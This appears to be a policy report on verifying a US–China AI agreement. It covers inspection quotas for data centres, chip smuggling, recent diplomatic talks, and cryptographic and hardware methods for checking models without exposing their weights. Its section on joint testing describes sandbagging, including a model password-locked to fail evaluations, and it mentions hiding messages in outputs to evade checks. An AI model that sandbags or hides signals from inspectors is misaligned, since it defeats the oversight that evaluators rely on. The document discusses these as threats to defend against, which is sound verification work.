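The five-year figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. Harack and colleagues make it more credible by assuming difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms, efficient training across scattered sites and a need to check even secret military uses. But the figure depends on "serious effort", and no rival governments have committed to one. The three reports are also not fully independent. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each worked on one of the other two, also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would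 be from separate teams.

The reports differ on how large a data centre must be to matter. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run, so inspectors may need to cover relatively small sites. A lower size threshold means each state has to declare more sites.

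### American and Chinese compute

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower share for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it counts the chips Chinese companies own rather than the chips located in China. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap.

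The five largest known AI data centres by compute are all American.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

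Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, which is lower than the figure in the table. The table's figure probably includes newer equipment. This would also explain why Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's, while the figures in the table give 5.5%.

Together the five American campuses hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. China had roughly two million at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of the total. In five visits, Chinese inspectors could therefore cover more than twice as much compute as all of China had then.

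But American compute is spread beyond a few giant campuses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, an older count, found that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 72% of the world total at the time, those sites held less than a quarter of American compute. Chinese inspectors who visited only the best-known campuses could have missed most of it.

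### Five campuses and fifty sites

How much each side can inspect depends heavily on the choice of quota. In a hypothetical case, state A has a million chips split evenly among five campuses, and state B has 200,000 split evenly among 50 sites. If each side makes five visits a year, B's inspectors can see all of A's compute, while A's inspectors see a tenth of B's.

Suppose the treaty limits network speeds, and one party secretly removes the limits from 20,000 chips. These chips would fill a tenth of one campus in A, or five sites in B. To compare the two, we divide each of A's campuses into 50 halls of 4,000 chips, each the size of one of B's sites. For the table, we assume that inspectors choose at random, search everything they are entitled to see and always recognise a violation.

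| Annual quota | A's chips seen | B's chips seen | Chance of exposing A | Chance of exposing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five visits each | 100% | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| A fifth of each side's sites | 20% | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| 20,000 chips on each side | 2% | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| A tenth of each side's chips | 10% | 10% | 41% | 42% |

Allowing each side the same number of visits strongly favours B. A quota of one-fifth of each side's sites exposes the same share of chips on both sides, but it favours A, which accepts one visit a year and has a four in five chance that inspectors choose a campus without the violation. Allowing each side to examine 20,000 chips also favours A, because its violation is hidden among five times as many chips as B's.

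Only the quota of a tenth of each side's chips gives both parties nearly the same chance of catching the other. But under this rule inspectors would enter 25 halls in A and only five sites in B, and A would have to show five times as many chips. A might accept this as a consequence of having more compute, or it might ask for something in return. The rule also requires managed access, since a team would enter five halls on a typical campus and stay out of the other 45. B would have to trust that A did not move equipment between halls after the inspectors chose which ones to enter.

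The treaty's threshold can matter even more than the quota. If the treaty covered only sites with at least 5,000 chips, A would have to declare all its sites and B none.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether inspection quotas should count chips or computing power. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger to have room for 100,000 Huawei chips. It assumes about 76% of them will be in place and expects the building to add 37,000 H100-equivalents, so each Huawei chip would have about half the computing power of an H100. Under a quota based on chip numbers, a country with weaker chips would have to show more of them for the same computing power. A quota based on computing power would avoid this, but the two governments would have to agree on a conversion rate for every new chip.

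### Military work, private owners and sites abroad

A cluster of AI chips can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at the same time. Daley points out that inspectors checking a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Even a team that only counted chips and traced cables would see some of this.

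There are signs that military and commercial work overlap in China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among companies it says have Chinese military backing, and in October a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought Nvidia's H200 chips. Large American cloud companies also sell services to the Pentagon. Public information does not show which country mixes military and commercial work more, so it is hard to say which would reveal more by letting inspectors into a typical data hall.

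The parties could exclude military halls from inspection, but those halls would then be the obvious place for a forbidden training run. A compromise might let inspectors confirm a closed hall's power supply and its connections to other halls without entering it. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easier for a new campus than an existing one.

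Private ownership makes access more complicated on the American side. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If these companies refused entry, the government might need warrants, as it does for private chemical plants. But it would be dealing with a few large companies, which is simpler than persuading a whole industry.

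AI companies often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for compute, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Amazon could let inspectors count chips at New Carlisle, but to learn what work runs there, they would also have to deal with Anthropic. The Chinese government can probably open a company's data centre to inspectors with less legal difficulty, though it could also stage the visit, as Moscow did at Biopreparat's institutes.

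Data centres in other countries raise a further problem. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule may reduce how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad while American companies keep expanding there.

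Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia. China could not admit American inspectors to the building without Malaysia's consent, and Malaysia, unlike the countries that hosted INF missiles, is not an ally of the state under inspection. The governments would also have to decide whether the site counted against China's quota, that of the owner's country, or neither.

### Chips outside the declared sites

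No complete list of sites exists, even for compute that nobody is trying to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its directory of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that the directory does not yet include. An agreement would need each state to declare its own sites and to use satellites and intelligence to check the other's declaration for omissions.

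Smuggling makes honest declarations more difficult. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The upper figure is more than Colossus 2 holds. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even a Chinese government that meant to comply with a treaty might leave smuggled chips off its list, since declaring them would expose the buyers and suppliers to American penalties. An amnesty for past imports could remove that reason for omitting them, but Congress would be unlikely to welcome it.

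American officials could trace many of China's other chips through Nvidia's sales records. They would have no such records for Huawei's chips unless Huawei handed them over or monitors watched its factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so this gap is small for now. China would face a much larger gap, because Nvidia and the American cloud companies hold most of the records it would need.

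These differences make a right to inspect undeclared sites valuable to both countries, but each would use it differently. The United States would probably look for smuggled or Chinese-made chips in China, where it has few informants. Chinese inspectors would have more public information to start from, but far more compute to account for.

### What the treaty data suggest

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days applying Uppsala University's treaty data to AI. One team's paper, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), compares the inspectors in different kinds of agreement. Bilateral treaties leave nearly all inspection to the parties. Institutions account for only 21% of all mechanisms in the data but carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications. They also tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other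 get a closer look at particular items.

That difference matters for data centres because counting chips means examining particular items, while looking for hidden rooms or undeclared sites requires access to an area. If the United States and China followed the bilateral pattern, they might write good rules for counting and poor ones for searching. Thirteen cases are too few to prove that an institution would search better, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's right of challenge inspection went unused for 25 years.

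Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. The treaty data offer little support for beginning with bilateral oversight, because a laboratory cannot inspect the government in return. A government can also use its own laws to compel a company, but not a rival state.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how much verification they provided. The score combines the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for national technical means and coverage of a weapon's lifecycle. START I scored 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 49. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons,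 but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19.

The team attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry". It argues that both sides in the American-Soviet agreements had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. Iran does not fit this explanation well, since it accepted intrusive inspections without gaining any right to inspect the other parties. States can also agree on strict inspections even when their sites are very different, as the Americans and Soviets did for Votkinsk and Magna.

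These scores rate the rules in each treaty, using weights the team chose, and don't measure how well inspectors detected cheating. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible for AI than deep access. That seems a reasonable guess about what states would accept first, but it is little guide to how much cheating such checks would catch.

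### Can secrecy and doubt feed each other?

Daley thinks attempts to verify limits on AI could become trapped in a cycle. His example is an American-Chinese agreement to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint technical body would receive records of chip use and compare them with inventories. If one side feared these records revealed too much, it would provide fewer of them, and the other side would become less certain of the first side's compliance. Opponents of the agreement could then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the original fear.

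He argues that better AI can speed up the cycle. Analysts could combine records of power use, chip shortages and equipment failures with public hiring information to work out when a laboratory planned to release a model. The inspected party would also have to consider what future systems might discover in the same records. Improved monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if it helped inspectors detect cheating.

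Past negotiations offer mixed support for this argument. Glitman's inspection plan for the INF Treaty, which kept growing, fits it well. In the test-ban talks, however, better seismology led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. One possible reason is that a distant seismometer detects little beyond earthquakes and explosions, while records of chip use contain much unrelated information.

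The cycle can end if some level of inspection meets both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, transparency and security. Daley accepts that this is possible and assumes a workable range for the sake of his argument. He worries that technical progress could narrow that range, or that domestic politics could push demands beyond it.

The earlier technical proposals suggest two ways a state might provide more assurance without exposing as much. Baker and colleagues describe independent layers of evidence, which would let a state withhold one kind of data and still provide others. Harack and colleagues would process secret data inside a facility that both sides had verified, so neither government would need to see the other's records. Both approaches require equipment that the two sides trust, and neither would stop opponents from demanding a higher standard, as Senator Helms's allies did during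 the delay over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

Daley's own remedy is to make monitoring "filterable", meaning that the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. He also proposes that independent experts test likely evasion methods before an agreement, so that politicians could not treat every imagined loophole as equally serious. These tests would help most if both governments accepted the same experts, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on inspection rules.

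Two of his other points matter for inspection quotas. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the model has been finished and copied, they are too late to prevent the violation, so annual visits would need continuous monitoring alongside them. Also, a state that expects a lasting advantage from being ahead has little reason to warn its rival. The United States, with 72% of recent compute, may see less benefit in reciprocal warning than China does.

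### American-Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have been discussing a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which would be a much more modest step than inspections. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports.

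Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments' statements promise to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the Chinese statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

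VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating shortly before the leaders met again in November. Officials planned to use the Shenzhen meeting to work out how to send warnings and share methods for testing advanced models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

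On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in any major military operation that used AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Visits to data centres would do little to help monitor compliance, because counting chips cannot show who gave a military order.

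The politics are discouraging for anything more intrusive. CNA reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought talks on AI safety had become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

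Chip sales could also give inspectors access. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, Washington might be able to relax some of its broad export bans. The Straits Times reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. A right to inspect those chips would be one-sided, like many American inspections of Russian nuclear plants in the 1990s, but China would receive hardware in return. China would have less reason to accept if it can manage without the chips, and Bessent said in November that it was ordering few H200s.

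Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation is on the agenda, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), but news reports up to early December mention no terms for inspecting data centres.

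## Checking a model without revealing its weights

Each side can learn how much the other can compute by counting its chips, but not what models it has made. If a treaty banned some kinds of training, or required safety tests before a model's release, inspectors would have to check the models themselves without seeing the weights, which are harder to protect during an inspection than a missile or a warhead.

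An American inspector who looked into an SS-25 canister at Votkinsk learned something about the missile but did not acquire one. Even a state with a full set of warhead drawings would need plutonium and a factory to build the warhead. But anyone who reads all of a model's weights has the model, and copying them can be quick. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in under half an hour.

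The lifecycle principle also fails because weights are easy to copy. A state can delete one set in front of inspectors and keep another elsewhere. Inspectors who examine one copy cannot tell what the state has done with the others, and its army may have retrained one of them for military use.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control instruments take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. But weights have one advantage over warheads, because a computer can compare two files digit by digit, whereas template checks on warheads, such as the one in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), depend on neutron counts that vary by chance.

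### Three claims to verify

A state might want to prove three things about its models. The first is identity, meaning that the model in front of the inspectors is the one it declared. Without this proof, a state could pass any test by submitting a harmless substitute. The second is training history, for instance that the developer stayed within a compute limit or left out data on biological weapons. The third and hardest is absence, meaning that the state is not training or running any other model.

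Checking a model's identity involves a single file. Checking its training history involves weeks or months of computation that has already finished, and developers can reach similar models by very different routes. Proving an absence involves every chip the state controls, including those at sites inspectors have never seen. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the special difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

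Researchers have proposed several methods, which differ in what they reveal and in whose equipment each side has to trust.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What may leak | Who must trust what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The weights, on the owner's computer | A short fingerprint | When the model changes | Inspectors must trust that the owner is using the file it hashed |
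| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and a calculation, on the owner's computer | A proof that anyone can check | Very little beyond the claim itself | Both trust the mathematics and the software, but not each other's chips |
| Re-running logged work | Weights, inputs and records, in a sealed room | Match or mismatch | The weights, if a machine in the room can transmit | Each trusts its own computers, and both trust a few simple parts |
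| Tests in a joint data centre | Weights and test questions | Agreed answers, such as pass or fail | Whatever the answers imply, and anything the hardware gives away | Both trust the same building and chips |

### Committing to one set of weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash.

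A state could hash each model it declares and give the hash to its rival on the day training ends. This commits the state to those weights without revealing them. If inspectors test a model months later, a computer at the site can hash the file and compare the result with the original hash. The rival learns nothing about how the model works, but it does learn when the model changed, and it could use the hash to confirm that a stolen copy was genuine.

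The owner can also commit to the weights in pieces. It divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. A two-terabyte model would have two million one-megabyte blocks. The owner could later show inspectors a single block and about 21 hashes, which would prove that the block belongs to the declared model while exposing only one two-millionth of the weights.

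A hash identifies an exact file, so it changes when developers round a model's weights to make it run faster, as they often do, even though this barely affects the answers. A treaty would therefore have to allow for frequent new versions, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers keep cryptographically secure records of every change. A more serious weakness is that a state could deposit the hash of one model and answer its users' questions with another.

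Zero-knowledge proofs, which use the same idea as the neutron comparison for warheads, can show that a particular calculation used the committed weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that the committed weights reach a claimed score on a public dataset. An owner who substituted other weights or changed the declared design would have a negligible chance of passing, and the auditor learns nothing more about the weights.

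Such a proof is better evidence of a model's identity than of its training history. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed to prove that a model reaches a certain score on inputs chosen by an auditor does not depend on how many steps the training took. This reduces the computation required, but it also means a developer who used forbidden data could produce the same proof. Other systems prove each training step separately and combine the results into one certificate. They are easiest to apply to fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, because the developer can change a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed.

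The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a cryptographic proof for each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put this at hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of weights. At 300 seconds a query, a service that answered a million queries a day would need about 3,500 machines producing proofs around the clock. Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster method that checks samples of the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer. They tested it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They tried to forge the intermediate values in three ways, and the method detected every forgery.

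Even a perfect proof with no overhead would cover only the calculations that the owner chose to prove. It could not show that the owner's other chips were idle.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors could also repeat some of the work and see whether they get the same result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system of this kind that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, published the working paper in June 2026.

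Taps on the network cables record evidence of what the chips have been doing. The evidence contains business secrets and customers' data, so the owner keeps it and gives the inspecting party only signed hashes. The inspecting party later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching records into a secure room. A computer there checks the records against the hashes, so the owner cannot rewrite them after learning which ones were picked. Computers in the room then repeat the recorded calculations and compare the results with the records. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

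Each side brings its own computers to repeat the work, and the two sides compare the results. Cankaya's working paper specifies that both sides need to trust only analogue components simple enough for both to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, divides a beam of light between two cables and contains no electronics. This avoids a problem that the designers of information barriers for warheads could not solve, because they needed one device that both sides could trust.

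The drawback is that a rival's computer handles the weights. The host is safe only if the agreed answer is all that can leave the room, whether by cable, by radio or inside the machine itself. The host would presumably insist on keeping or destroying the inspecting party's computers afterwards. Moving the work elsewhere would be riskier still. Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists re-running declared work at an international agency's facility, which would require a state to let its models leave its territory.

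Rounding can also make two computers give different results even when neither has been tampered with. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. AI chips perform vast numbers of such additions, often in different orders, and engineers have tended to treat the resulting differences as noise. A cheat could blame rounding for such differences while hiding messages in a model's output or concealing extra work on the same server.

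*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the noise is avoidable. Modern software for running trained models gives results that inspectors can reproduce down to the last bit if they know certain facts about the hardware and software. This matters for Cankaya's proposal because the inspected party could not blame a mismatch on noise. However, the paper is not independent support for the proposal, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names Cankaya as its author too. The result applies to running finished models, whereas checking claims about training history requires inspectors to repeat some of the training.

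Training is harder to repeat because thousands of chips work on each step together. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with commercial models, divides the work into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the training steps. A protected computer loads the weights for one block and checks their hashes against the record. It then repeats the calculation and compares its results with the recorded ones. The block fails if the relative difference exceeds an agreed tolerance. A small block takes little computation to check, but a developer who stays just inside the tolerance at every step might be able to push the training in an undeclared direction over thousands of steps.

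If the two sides' computers disagree about a long calculation, a referee can settle the dispute by repeating a single step, which exposes very little of the model. Anchuri and colleagues present a procedure in which two competing servers find that step by comparing their results at the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the stretch in which they first diverge. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so a calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

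### How many checks are enough?

If a share f of the logged work is false and inspectors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

As with the sample of chips in a data centre, if 1% of the log is false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing it, however long the log is. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the false share, so catching a false share of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks and 0.01% about 30,000.

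This matters for states of unequal size. The previous section's invented state A has a million chips and state B has 200,000, so 1% of the work occupies 10,000 chips in A but only 2,000 in B. To have the same chance of detecting 2,000 chips' worth of false work, B's inspectors would need about 1,500 checks in A, while A's inspectors would need about 300 in B. If human teams had to make these checks in person, the fivefold difference would be a serious grievance. Computers in a sealed room could do the extra checks without anyone travelling, so unequal quotas might be much easier to accept here than at missile bases.

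The calculation assumes that every check is accurate. If 1% of entries were false and inspectors recognised only half of the false entries they checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. If one honest entry in a thousand failed to match because of rounding or a faulty chip, 300 checks would produce at least one false accusation about a quarter of the time. Exact reproduction therefore benefits an honest host as much as the inspectors.

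Above all, the log must be complete. If a tenth of the chips do secret work that never enters the log, inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The owner must later be able to show that its declared jobs account for all of this traffic. According to MIRI, the device would also remove hidden messages from the data, which would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work.

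Traffic is only part of the evidence, because a training run can go on for weeks while sending very little data out of the building. Inspectors would also have to compare the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in the time. If 10,000 chips were busy for only 90% of a month, the idle time would equal 1,000 chips working all month. A party could also finish a secret model and carry it out on a few storage drives, which would be much harder for guards to spot than a missile stage leaving Votkinsk. None of this equipment would record anything at a hidden site.

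### Tests in a jointly built data centre

Repeating a calculation can show that a state described it truthfully, but not whether the model is dangerous. To learn that, the parties have to test the model. The developer wants to keep the weights secret during testing, and the inspectors want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass.

Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre, where the developer would bring the weights and the inspectors would bring the test questions. The computers would check the weights against the declared hash, run the test and release the agreed information, such as whether the model can help design a pathogen beyond a certain standard. They would then erase everything else.

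Vaynman's point that a host can control a fixed camera better than a human inspector also applies to software. An article in Lawfare argues that both sides can examine every byte of a program to confirm that it keeps and sends only what the task requires. It reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the American company Anthropic recently demonstrated how parties could inspect code together like this. But this control doesn't extend to the chips that run the code.

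A corrupted chip could copy the weights even if the parties had read the program carefully. Some AI chips already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code runs out of reach of the machine's owner. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which code it ran. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), relying on an earlier report, finds that this protection does not yet extend across several AI chips, which the largest models need just to run. Nvidia has indicated that it will. Scher and Thiergart consider secure testing nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but warn that existing chips may have flaws that a well-resourced state could exploit.

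An attestation can also give too much reassurance. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an attestation is evidence that particular code ran, not that the code enforced the right disclosure rules.

Answering an inspector's questions also leaks some information. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside a protected environment reads the host's files and answers true-or-false questions from the inspecting party. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take 200 billion sessions. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, so a session might easily reveal how large a model is or which method its developers used. Limiting answers protects weights much better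 than it protects ideas, so the parties would have to agree on the questions as well as their number.

The host might also try to fool the tests. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A developer could train a model to fail difficult questions unless it saw a password. The hash would match and every calculation would be genuine, but the test results would mislead the inspectors. Inspectors could briefly retrain the model inside the centre to bring out hidden abilities, but this would take more time and require the host to agree to a more intrusive test.

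The parties would also have to decide where to put the building. If it stood in one of the two countries, the other would have to send its most valuable models into its rival's territory. A neutral country would be safer for both, but its government would need to guard a site that many intelligence services would want to enter.

### What nobody has tried against a hostile state

Most of these methods are still designs or small experiments. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. Cankaya offers his design partly to find out where experts disagree. The demonstration by Anthropic and the British institute was between an American company and an allied government, and neither had much reason to sabotage it.

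The experiments have also mostly tested weak attacks. Anchuri and colleagues tried forgeries that were natural first ideas, while a state could spend years developing something better. Leading models are also far larger than Llama-2-7B. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured information leakage and found ways to reduce it, but this work covered six narrowly defined verification tasks, not a whole inspection regime.

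Testing also cannot fully confirm a promise of privacy. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers can disprove such a promise by finding an attack that breaks it, but a failed attack proves little because someone may find a stronger one. It adds that researchers have shown information leaking between users who share machines with several AI chips. A computer's timing and power use can reveal secrets even when the data are sealed.

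Researchers have studied the political side even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and acknowledges that active concealment needs more research.

The 1967 field test, in which the host's technicians secretly tampered with the instruments, would be a good model for the missing experiment. For AI, one team could run a data centre and try to hide a training run, a second could try to find it, and a third could try to steal the weights during the checks. Governments could begin with teams from their own side, as the Americans did, but they would learn more if the rival's experts took part.

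### Published and guarded weights

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released the weights of leading models for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret. American companies also publish some models, though, and any company may hold back its best. Suppose that one state's leading developers publish their weights and the other's do not, and that both states accept the same right to check declared models.

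The publishing state gives up almost nothing when inspectors check the identity of a published model, because they can download the file, hash it and run any test they like at home. The guarding state has to bring secret and very expensive weights into a room with its rival's computers. If each inspection carried a 1% chance of leaking the weights, ten inspections a year would carry nearly a 10% chance of a leak. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, the publishing state would easily meet the security requirement for these checks, but the guarding state might not.

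The imbalance is smaller for training history. Published weights do not include the training data, the methods or the record of failed attempts, which the developer may guard as closely as its rivals guard theirs. Inspecting training records could therefore expose both states to a similar degree. It might even harm the publishing state more, if its developers depend on clever methods to make up for having fewer chips.

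Publishing some models does little to prove that a state has no others. A state that publishes ten may be training an eleventh in secret, and its rival would want to see that one. Publication can also make checks harder, because anyone can run a published model anywhere. If inspectors find one on an undeclared cluster in a third country, they can't tell from the weights who put it there. The publishing state also can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company that has kept its weights secret can switch the model off. A state that keeps its own weights secret would therefore probably demand tests before the other side publishes, which would interfere with how the other side does business.

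The exchange would be unequal if one state inspected a published model while the other inspected a secret one. Inspectors of the published model would have equal rights on paper but little to discover, as at Magna after the last Pershing motors had left. The state with the secret model would have reason to ask for its rival's unpublished models or training records instead, along with notice of future releases. In return, it could offer tests of its own models in the joint data centre. It could also offer access to advanced chips if its rival still thought the exchange unequal, as the United States added money to its uranium deal with Russia.

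Models with published weights could be most useful before any treaty exists. The two sides could try out the taps, sealed rooms and tests on them, much as Russian and American experts at Livermore practised on plutonium that did not come from weapons. Neither side would lose anything if the weights leaked, so each could let the other's specialists attack the equipment as hard as they liked.
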